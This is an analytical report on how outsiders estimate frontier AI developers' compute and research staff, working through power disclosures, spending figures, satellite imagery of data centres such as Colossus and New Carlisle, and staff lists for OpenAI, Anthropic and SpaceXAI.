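OpenAI added 1,300 megawatts in 2025 and, by Epoch's estimates, 1.36 million H100e, or about 1,040 per megawatt. A developer would get that ratio if about two-thirds of its new power went to Blackwells. OpenAI would have finished the year with 1.28 million H100e if it had installed only Hoppers in 2025, and 1.96 million if it had installed only Blackwells. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that OpenAI's purchases resembled everyone else's. A customer of that size may have received Blackwells earlier than most, in which case the estimate is too low.

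OpenAI seems to have rounded its power figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts. The resulting error of up to 50 megawatts is a quarter of the 2023 figure but under 3% of the 2025 one. Epoch AI measured the bars on OpenAI's chart but gained no precision, because their heights match the rounded labels. After adjustments, Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval extends further below the estimate than above it because OpenAI may have been quoting the power of whole facilities.

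Nvidia's annual report provides a rough check. Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so OpenAI would have been using about 13% of them. Companies often start to mention a customer at 10% of revenue. OpenAI's estimated share of the chips is roughly consistent with that threshold, although Nvidia's wording leaves it unclear whether OpenAI accounted for more than 10% of its revenue.

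### From dollars to chips

The spending method needs only one line:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and a customer with a long contract pays for all of them, whether or not the chips are busy. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI uses a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 an hour:

3,580,000,000 ÷ (1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

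The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. The price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that, because it signs longer contracts and uses cheaper Amazon and Google chips, but its bill may also include storage and other services, which would raise the apparent price. Epoch uses a range of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour.

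The spending rate is harder, because the available figures were totals for whole years: $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025, both reported by the news site The Information. Neither is the rate on 31 December 2024. If spending grew steadily by a factor *g* each year and had reached the rate *r* on that date, the following year would cost:

*r* × (*g* − 1) ÷ ln *g*

Under steady growth, the ratio of the two totals is also *g*, so *g* is 6.8 ÷ 2.5, or 2.72, and *r* is about $4.0 billion a year. But if most of the increase came late in 2025, Anthropic was still spending relatively little when the year began. Epoch's central case assumes that the growth rate during 2025 was 16% above the average between the two years, which lowers *r* to about $3.6 billion a year.

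Anthropic's own accounts now allow a better calculation. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), a Reuters report on the document Anthropic prepared for selling shares, gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times the 2024 figure and 8% above the leaked one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, only $2.33 billion of that fell in the first half of the year, so the second half cost $5.0 billion, more than twice as much. At that pace, spending would grow 4.6-fold in a year, and the rate at the start of 2025 would be about $3.1 billion a year. At the same price per hour as before, Anthropic would have had about 182,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Epoch's estimate was 15% higher, a difference well within its error range.

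According to the filing, Anthropic records the expense as compute becomes available to it. Paying this year for chips that will arrive next year does not inflate this year's figure, so the formula can use the reported expense with little or no adjustment.

Spending figures can also put a ceiling on an amount nobody has disclosed. SpaceX's accounts show that its combined cost for cloud computing and infrastructure rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, without separating the two. Epoch estimates that SpaceX's AI laboratory was probably renting between $1 billion and $2 billion of compute a year from outside, or 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour. A supplier's accounts can also provide a ceiling. CoreWeave earned $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Meta therefore paid CoreWeave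 less than $200 million that quarter, although its contract would eventually be worth about $2.3 billion a year.

### OpenAI measured both ways

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, coincidentally the same amount The Information reported for Anthropic a year later. OpenAI's reported spending rose to $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch ran both methods and compared them.

| OpenAI's compute | From power | From spending |
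|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million H100e (1.14–2.41 million) |

(The power figures differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run of the same model.)

At the end of 2025 the two results are 6% apart. The methods share few inputs, so this is good evidence that neither is badly wrong, although with intervals this wide some of the agreement must be luck. If spending grew steadily between the two annual totals, OpenAI was spending about $24 billion a year by December 2025. Across 1.74 million H100e, that is $1.60 per H100e-hour. A SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025 found three-year rental prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, so OpenAI's implied price was at the top of the market range.

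The power and spending figures agree less well for the end of 2024. The same calculation gives a spending rate of about $10.2 billion a year, which across 384,000 H100e is $3.03 an hour, well above the going rate. Late growth in 2025 could explain some of the difference. If OpenAI's spending rate grew 3.2-fold that year, as its power did, it began the year at about $8.7 billion, which gives a price of $2.58, still high. Either OpenAI's bill covered more than chips, or its fleet at the end of 2024 was larger than the power figure implies. Epoch prefers the power model for both years because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly, while its year-end spending rate has to be inferred. That reason is sound, but the prices suggest that 384,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

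### Anthropic at the end of 2025

Anthropic has not disclosed its power use. Its filing describes a fleet of Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips but doesn't give the split between them. The best available figure is 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, from OpenAI's memo to its investors.

Epoch AI cannot use Nvidia's sales mix to convert this figure, since much of Anthropic's fleet is Trainium2. It judges from the size of Anthropic's main campus that these chips took up about 52% of the power, with a range of 35 to 70%. For the rest it uses 977 H100e per megawatt, halfway between its averages for Nvidia chips and for TPUs. After a 1% upward correction to Trainium2's efficiency, the blend is:

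0.52 × 754 × 1.01 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 865 H100e per megawatt

Multiplying by 1,377 megawatts, the central value of Epoch's range for the memo's figure, gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

The Trainium2 share is partly a guess, but raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 to 1.11 million. The share also fits other evidence. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, so Anthropic would have been using 58% of them, which is plausible for by far the largest outside customer. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* reports that Anthropic paid Amazon $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025, citing figures obtained by Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the industry. Judging from the half-year figures in the filing, that was about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending over the period,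 though some of it will have paid for Nvidia chips.

About four-fifths of the squared error in the estimate comes from the 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic's power, which is hard to reconcile with its spending. On the reported figures, Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, but had about 75% as much power at the end of the year.

Timing explains part of the gap, because Anthropic's spending rose steeply in the second half of 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* gives Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $11.6 billion, and Tom's Hardware reports that this was $2.08 for each dollar spent on compute. Anthropic therefore spent about $5.6 billion on compute in that quarter and, since the half-year total was $8.95 billion, about $3.4 billion in the first quarter. It had averaged $2.5 billion a quarter in the second half of 2025. Its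 spending rate at the end of 2025 was therefore roughly $12 billion a year, about half of OpenAI's.

Efficiency explains a little more of the gap, because Anthropic's fleet does less work per megawatt than OpenAI's, so 75% of OpenAI's power corresponds to about 68% of its compute. Lower prices could explain how Anthropic got two-thirds of the compute for half the spending. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e for $12 billion a year, it was paying $1.15 per H100e per hour, 28% less than OpenAI. Amazon's and Google's own chips carry no Nvidia profit margin, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. However, that estimate is of Google's own cost, not the price it charges Anthropic. A rate of $1.15 is also below even the $1.20 that Epoch uses as the bottom of its range for Meta's rentals.

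The memo's 1.4 gigawatts may also have included cooling. If so, a typical ratio of total power to chip power of 1.3 would leave 1.08 gigawatts for the chips, or about 930,000 H100e. Epoch's lower limit of 1.0 gigawatts largely allows for this. If Anthropic paid the same $1.60 an hour as OpenAI, its $12 billion would have rented about 860,000 H100e. The accounts therefore suggest the lower half of Epoch's interval, between 0.85 and 1.2 million H100e, though the size of the main campus is evidence against a much lower figure.

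### Figures from interested parties

OpenAI's memo deserves suspicion because, according to taekim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI was presenting its lead in compute to investors as a reason to prefer it to Anthropic. A low figure for Anthropic would help that case, yet the spending evidence suggests that the memo's 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic is, if anything, too high. The mismatch is therefore more likely to come from an honest mistake or a difference in definitions than from bias. Before discounting an interested party's figure, it helps to ask which direction that party would lean.

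The same test applies to OpenAI's account of itself. A company raising money has a reason to overstate its size, and no outsider has audited the gigawatts OpenAI reports. Epoch's model uses a range from 10% below the stated figure to 20% above it, although this motive would justify allowing more room below than above. Making the range symmetric would lower the estimate for OpenAI by about 4%, much less than the uncertainty about the chip mix.

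Because of the memo, Epoch widens its range for Anthropic's power to between 1.0 and 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch is nonetheless almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute than Anthropic at the time, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

### Compute behind other companies' products

Epoch's totals include the chips that run Anthropic's model, Claude, on the cloud companies' own services, but exclude those that run OpenAI's models at Microsoft. Anthropic treats the cloud company's cut of each sale as an expense, whereas until 2026 OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales and paid for none of the computing. Under a new agreement, OpenAI has received no share of those sales since April 2026, which weakens the case for counting the chips as OpenAI's.

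The compute involved depends on how much the clouds sell. For 2025, Epoch started from a report that Anthropic had paid its cloud partners $360 million in fees. It assumed that Anthropic's gross margin on the clouds' sales (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) was 40 to 80%, and that Anthropic gave the clouds about half of it, so the fees would be 20 to 40% of sales. It concluded that the sales were roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models.

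Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), another Reuters report, shows that this was far too low. Sales through Amazon and Google were $2.16 billion, or 47% of revenue, and the fees were $351 million. Epoch's estimate of the fees was almost exactly right, but the two companies collected only 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Anthropic's margins were thinner than Epoch assumed. In the first half of 2025, the company kept only 12% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers.

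OpenAI came closer, despite its interest in the matter. It had complained that Anthropic's revenue rate in early 2026 would be about a quarter lower under OpenAI's accounting rules. Epoch inferred from this that OpenAI believed somewhat more than 25% of Anthropic's sales went through cloud providers.

Epoch calculated that cloud sales used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. With twice the sales, the share is probably nearer 20%. Excluding the chips used for cloud sales gives OpenAI 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic about 950,000. Including them for both, with 25% added to OpenAI's total for Microsoft, gives 2.2 million and 1.19 million. Either way, Anthropic had about 55% as much compute as OpenAI, compared with 68% on the published estimates. The 25% was a central guess in Epoch AI's May 2026 version, with 50% as the upper limit. It is also unclear whether the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo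 included the chips used for Anthropic's cloud sales. If not, Anthropic's total should be higher.

### Spending in 2026

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $7.33 billion it spent in all of 2025. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's compute spending had been growing about 4-fold a year from $433 million in 2023, while OpenAI's grew about 3-fold. The 4-fold rate is consistent with Anthropic's accounts, in which spending rose 4.1-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. If Anthropic spends only as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its 2026 total will be about $29 billion, nearly 60% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend that year.

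Estimates based on such figures need to separate spending from commitments, which can cover many years. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing obligations in the coming year, about 13 times its current rate. That figure must be a total for many years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* cites $895 billion in commitments from the amended filing, of which only about $70 billion is due within twelve months.

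Converting the third-quarter figure into chips is harder than it was for 2025 because the price is no longer stable. At $1.60 an hour, $40 billion a year would rent about 2.9 million H100e. But rental prices rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026, and at $2.08 an hour the same spending would rent only 2.2 million. Anthropic also ran short of capacity and bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which the company said costs significantly more than its long contracts. Prices can go much higher. Google agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or $4.50 an hour for each H100e. If Anthropic had paid that rate for half of its third-quarter compute spending and $1.60 for the rest, it would have had about 1.9 million H100e. Anthropic's spending is now known from its own accounts, but the estimate of its fleet still ranges from about 1.9 million to 2.9 million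 H100e, depending on the price assumed.

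## Starting from data centres that can be seen from outside

Power and spending figures come from developers, their suppliers or their rivals, but outsiders can observe data centres directly. A large site needs land, a grid connection, cooling equipment and permits, all of which are hard to hide. Outsiders can also use photographs of a site to check its owner's claims. When Elon Musk announced that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI published a satellite image that showed enough cooling for only 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch later estimated that the site did not pass 900 megawatts until June 2026.

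Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Removing that much heat usually takes large machines on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. Rows of backup diesel generators and a nearby substation also help distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

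### From photographs to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the procedure. Researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases, and occasionally by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data centre, for example, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. They then count the cooling units and the fans on each one, which takes images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the type of unit and the number and size of its fans into a cooling capacity. The next step is:

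IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which equals 211.7 megawatts under the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts for every 3 gallons a minute.

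Few sites allow such a close check. Where Epoch had another reference value, such as a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch tuned the model on those same values, so it may do worse at new sites. The product specifications also leave room for errors of up to a factor of 2. Epoch thinks its estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the estimates are within a factor of about 1.54.

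Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Recognising the equipment takes skill, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

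Permits provide a second estimate. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less, so backup capacity may only give a lower bound on the site's peak power. Permits can also omit equipment. In April 2026, campaign groups sued xAI, alleging that it was running gas turbines without permits at the power site for its Memphis data centres. The groups believed there were 33 turbines, and the state regulator later confirmed 46. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, though some may have arrived after the earlier counts.

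An estimator who has several sources can compare them. Epoch had six estimates of total power per building at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch chose 147 as the most trustworthy.

The last step divides IT power by the power each installed chip needs. Epoch seldom knows which chips are inside, so it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying a quarter earlier. A wrong guess can introduce more error than the power estimate usually does, because GB200s provide 1.76 times as many H100e per megawatt as Hoppers. The method works best when someone discloses the type of chip.

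### SpaceXAI at the end of 2025

SpaceXAI, the former xAI, is the developer best suited to this method because nearly all its compute was at two sites in Memphis. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, it holds 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwells, a breakdown that came from Musk:

200,000 + 30,000 × 2.53 ≈ 276,000 H100e

Anthropic, which rented the site in 2026, spoke of over 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts, which fits.

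A chip count does not show whether all the chips could run. An image from September 2025 shows that SpaceXAI had removed some of the chillers while it was still building large cooling towers, and Epoch lowered its estimate of running compute to 209,000 H100e. Epoch restored the full figure from 7 November, because a third substation was due to start supplying power that autumn. An image from February 2026 shows the substation connected, but nobody outside the company knows exactly when it was connected. If that happened after the new year, SpaceXAI had 67,000 fewer H100e running at the end of 2025 than Epoch assumes.

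At Colossus 2, SpaceX's stock-market filing made the estimate much tighter. In September 2025, the site had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. If all the chips were GB200s, that would support about 242,000 H100e, or between 173,000 and 339,000 allowing for an error of a factor of 1.4 either way. If they were Hoppers, the central estimate would be only 138,000. The filing, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of "compute power". The number and type of chips give 278,000 H100e without the cooling model.

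The filing does not define "compute power", but the company seems to have counted only the servers. Its figures imply 1,909 watts per chip, which is closer to the 1,833 watts Epoch calculates for a GB200's share of its server than to the 2,090 watts Epoch uses when other IT equipment is included. Adding 14% for that equipment gives Epoch's figure of 239 megawatts of IT power.

The filing is the developer's own account, but a company risks legal penalties for false statements in such a document, and the chillers in the photographs are consistent with it. The filing does not give an exact date for each cluster, so Epoch takes the dates from the images. Epoch counts the first cluster as running from October 2025, when the gas turbines looked connected. The second cluster, of 110,000 GB300s, was probably not running in January 2026, because Epoch still saw only enough equipment for the first.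 It was running by April. Epoch allows a 33% chance that part of it was running by 31 December 2025.

Colossus 1 and the first cluster of Colossus 2 together had 554,000 H100e. Epoch adds about 61,000 (range 30,000 to 122,000) for rented cloud compute and smaller sites.

Epoch has published two totals for the end of 2025. Its announcement of September 2026 gives 615,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 551,000 to 700,000. Its methodology page gives 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The lower total is 554,000 plus 61,000. The higher one is the median of a model that includes the second cluster, which can only add to the total.

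The inputs on the methodology page reproduce the higher figure. The second cluster adds nothing in two-thirds of the model's runs, and in most of the others it adds enough to put the total in the upper half of all results. The lower half is therefore almost all runs without the second cluster, and the overall median falls about three-quarters of the way up those runs (0.5 ÷ 0.67). At that point, rented compute and smaller sites supply about 81,000 H100e instead of 61,000, which brings the total to 635,000.

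The announced figures probably came from a version of the model without the second cluster. The lower end of the announced interval is below the 554,000 H100e that the methodology page gives as certain, so that version must also have included some uncertainty about the two main sites. Epoch's changelog lists only the first release, on 3 September, and doesn't mention a change to the model. The two totals differ by 3%, and the higher one is better because it accounts for the second cluster. With either total, SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval of the five developers that Epoch covers.

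Images can also roughly confirm that a company has carried out its plans. The filing announced a further expansion of Colossus 2 by at least 220,000 GB300s, and Epoch counts it as complete in June 2026, which brings the site to 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts of IT power. The cooling equipment in the images could support about 850 megawatts and the turbines about 900. Both figures are close enough to 946 to show that most of the expansion had happened, but not whether the last tenth of the chips was running.

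### Project Rainier

Amazon built a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. The campus has no external cooling equipment to count, because Amazon cools the chips directly with air. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead combines regulatory filings and outside reports with images of roofs and generators, which indicate when each building started operating.

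Epoch counts the first seven buildings as running from June 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. It estimates that they held 300,000 H100e, or about 457,000 Trainium2 chips. In October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of these chips were already running in Indiana, 9% more than Epoch's estimate. Four more buildings looked ready by 23 December, which brought the campus to 626 megawatts of IT power. At 871 watts per chip:

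626,000,000 ÷ 871 ≈ 719,000 chips, and 719,000 × 0.656 ≈ 471,000 H100e

Epoch rounds this to about 700,000 chips and 470,000 H100e. If the four newer buildings were not yet running at the end of the year, the figure falls to 300,000. The number of buildings in service therefore affects the estimate more than the 9% difference in the chip count.

Anthropic is widely reported to be the campus's only or main user, so 470,000 H100e is a reasonable floor for its whole fleet, about 40% of Epoch's central estimate of 1.19 million. Amazon has another large site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, which at least one industry analyst also assigns to Anthropic. Epoch concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 at the two sites, besides the Nvidia and Google chips it rented elsewhere.

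OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts without specifying whether that included cooling, and the two campuses offer some evidence on this. The Mississippi site would need about 265 megawatts of IT power, bringing the total for both campuses to 891 megawatts. If the memo's figure included cooling, Anthropic had only about 1.08 gigawatts for its chips, and the two campuses would have left fewer than 200 megawatts for all its Nvidia and Google chips. That is possible, but it seems low for a company that rented significant numbers of both. If Anthropic used the whole Mississippi site, the memo's figure more likely referred to IT power, which makes a fleet of more than a million H100e more likely.

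### What satellite images miss

A satellite image rarely shows who is using a data centre. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the user of Google's Omaha site, which has about 199,000 H100 equivalents, as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Cloud companies often keep their customers secret, and several customers may share one site. Images therefore reveal much more about a developer with its own campus than about one like OpenAI, whose compute in 2025 was spread more widely.

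A finished building may also be empty. Buildings 12 to 16 at New Carlisle all had roofs by September 2025, but Epoch did not count any of them as running until March 2026, because some of their generators still looked incomplete in February. Someone counting roofs at the end of 2025 would have estimated Anthropic's capacity there at 686,000 H100e instead of 471,000. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a site is running. Its figures still describe capacity rather than actual use, and a typical AI data centre draws only 60 to 80% of its maximum power on average.

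The largest gap is in small sites, because many data centres below 100 megawatts attract no news coverage. Together they could hold a great deal of compute. Sites in the United States are also better documented than those elsewhere, partly because many American local governments publish their permits online, although Epoch has also studied Huawei's Horinger data centre.

Coverage has improved since early 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al.) estimated that its dataset of about 500 systems held 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The dataset included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Epoch AI's current database has nearly 100 sites with about 15 gigawatts of IT power. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's operational AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

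Dividing the compute at a developer's known sites by 46% is not a reliable way to estimate its total, because coverage varies so much between developers. For SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, this would turn 554,000 H100e at the two Colossus sites into 1.2 million, nearly twice Epoch's estimate. For Anthropic, it would turn New Carlisle's 471,000 H100e into about 1.02 million, which is plausible only by coincidence.

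## Counting the researchers a developer already employs

The simplest way to estimate a developer's research staff is to list them by name. Anyone can check an entry by confirming that the person holds the job. A list also requires no assumptions about the labour market, whereas an estimate based on how many people have trained in the field has to assume how many of them stay in it. If 400 names are confirmed, the developer employs at least 400 people. An outsider still has to work out how many people the list leaves out and which of the people on it do research.

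### Who counts as a researcher

For this count, a researcher is someone who spends most of their working time designing, running or interpreting experiments on AI models. This definition includes safety researchers and the research engineers who write training code, with or without a doctorate. It excludes engineers who maintain data centres or build products, data workers who write and grade training examples, and sales staff. A developer needs these other workers too, but hiring more of them does not directly increase the number of research ideas it can test.

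Job titles are little help in applying the definition, because OpenAI and Anthropic give many researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". The companies can distinguish their researchers from other staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, compares how much the company's researchers and other teams use coding agents.

The choice of definition can roughly halve the total, as Anthropic's case shows. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, provides a partial breakdown. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the study found that the technical share of staff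 fell from 61% to 56% in a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If 56% of the 5,300 employees are technical, that is about 3,000 people. Excluding junior staff, who make up 14% of the technical departments, leaves about 2,550.

Most of those 3,000 are probably engineers. Job advertisements give a rough idea of how many are researchers. In Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, research accounts for 12% of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026, and sales and related work for 31%. If 12% of all employees were researchers, Anthropic would have about 640. The true share is probably higher, since a young AI company employs proportionally more researchers and sales roles were only 17% of the advertisements a year earlier. If half of the 940 early employees and 20% of everyone added since were researchers, the total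 would be:

0.5 × 940 + 0.2 × 4,360 ≈ 1,340

A range of 600 to 1,300 researchers is therefore reasonable, but it rests on guessed shares. Total headcount is at least four times as high.

Data workers and contractors complicate comparisons between developers. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 open roles for human data work at SpaceXAI but no dedicated labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which tend to outsource this work or advertise it less visibly. The same job may therefore be done by an employee at one developer and by a contractor's worker at another. For *AI companies*, its database of revenue, staff and spending, Epoch AI looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff and leaves out part-time data contractors, but it warns that its sources do not all measure staff in the same way.

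### Where totals and names come from

Stock-market filings are the most reliable source for a total. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the figure of 5,300 comes from page 228 of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Most developers do not publish such a document, so outsiders rely on executives' remarks and leaks to journalists. Epoch AI has 51 staff counts from such sources, only 16 of which specify a division. For OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI has also had to use staff counts older than its revenue figures.

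Epoch records 52 staff at OpenAI on 31 December 2016, but this may be too high for that date. The figure comes from a tax form that counts everyone employed during the calendar year, including people who left before the year ended.

Professional-network profiles list names, job titles and dates. They miss people who have no profile or who conceal their employer, and they include some who left and never updated their profile. Coverage is probably best for sales staff and recruiters, who need to be easy to find, so sorting a developer's profiles by job title may understate the share of researchers.

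Author lists of papers are better evidence that someone does research, but they vary widely in whom they include. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 contributors, some of them from outside DeepMind. The Chinese developer DeepSeek listed about 200 people in its December 2024 report on its V3 model. It grouped them into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, and marked those who had already left. Few developers give this much detail, and many system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, name only the company. Author lists also miss people whose work is secret or unfinished.

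Job advertisements show whom a developer wants to hire, which can differ greatly from whom it employs. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings may not exist yet. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip design were 3% of its listed roles, so it was advertising about 700 roles. But it planned to add 3,500 people by the end of the year, or five for each listed role. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's advertisements, which shows when an advertisement disappears but not whether the company filled the job.

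American visa filings add job titles, workplaces and salaries, but they are more useful for checking what a developer pays its researchers than for counting them. Before hiring someone on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, an employer has to file an application with the Department of Labor, which publishes the data without the worker's name. An application may cover several positions, an extension for an existing employee, or a job that nobody ends up taking. Citizens, permanent residents and holders of most other visas do not appear.

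### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

An outsider with two lists of names can estimate how many people are on neither. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture, and biologists use it to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose that one list, taken from papers, has 400 of a developer's researchers, and another, taken from professional profiles, has 300. If 150 people are on both, the first list contains half of the people on the second. If the second list is a fair sample of all the researchers, the first must also contain about half of them, so the total is:

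400 × 300 ÷ 150 = 800

The two lists together have 550 different names, so an estimated total of about 800 researchers means about 250 are on neither list. Allowing only for chance, the 90% interval for the total is about 740 to 860.

That interval is too narrow, because it assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. Prominent researchers write more papers and also tend to keep public profiles. Suppose the developer really has 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 are prominent:

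| | Prominent | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| On the list from papers | 175 | 225 | 400 |
| On the list from profiles | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| On both | 105 | 45 | 150 |

The totals match those in the first example, so the method again gives 800, which is 20% too low. The prominent people inflate the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

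An estimator who can tell the two groups apart can correct the error by estimating each one separately. The prominent group comes to 175 × 150 ÷ 105 = 250 and the others to 225 × 150 ÷ 45 = 750, which add up to the correct total of 1,000. Seniority or number of papers could serve as a rough dividing line. Estimating the groups separately still misses people who could not appear on either list, such as a secret team whose members keep no profiles.

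Some errors make the result too high. If the estimator misses 15 of the 150 shared names, perhaps because they are spelled differently, the estimate rises to 889. Former employees on an old author list also raise it, since they are unlikely to match a current profile. This should matter less at Anthropic than elsewhere. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* quotes the head of Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, as saying that very few people have left. Falsely matching two different people with the same name lowers the estimate.

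### Staff figures for six developers

OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The News International's *From AI layoffs to hiring frenzy*. Vedomosti's *OpenAI планирует почти удвоить штат сотрудников до конца года* (2026) gives the same numbers. Both articles repeat a Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. Vedomosti adds that OpenAI expected to hire an average of 12 people a day. At that pace, it would have had about 6,800 employees by 30 September if few people left. Comparing OpenAI's March figure with Anthropic's 5,300 in September would probably make Anthropic look larger when it was actually smaller.

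Growth in OpenAI's total headcount is a poor guide to growth in its research staff. Research made up 7% of its advertised roles in March. If the 3,500 additional employees followed that pattern, only about 250 of them would be researchers.

Researchers are harder to count when their laboratory is part of a larger company. Alphabet's accounts give a headcount for the whole company but not for Google DeepMind. Press reports in October 2025 put Meta Superintelligence Labs at just under 3,000 people after it cut about 600 jobs, and that total included product and infrastructure teams. Antena 3 reported that SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, had 22,000 employees when it listed on the stock market in June 2026, but that figure includes people who build rockets and satellites, so it is only a very loose upper limit for SpaceXAI.

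| Developer | Figure | Date | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4,500 | March 2026 | All employees |
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | All employees |
| Google DeepMind | Not separated in Alphabet's accounts | – | – |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Just under 3,000 | October 2025 | Everyone in the division |
| SpaceXAI | Fewer than 22,000 | June 2026 | All of SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | About 200 | December 2024 | Names on one report, including some former staff |

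The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are company totals, and DeepSeek's comes from an old list that may have been incomplete even when it was compiled, so none of them is a count of researchers.

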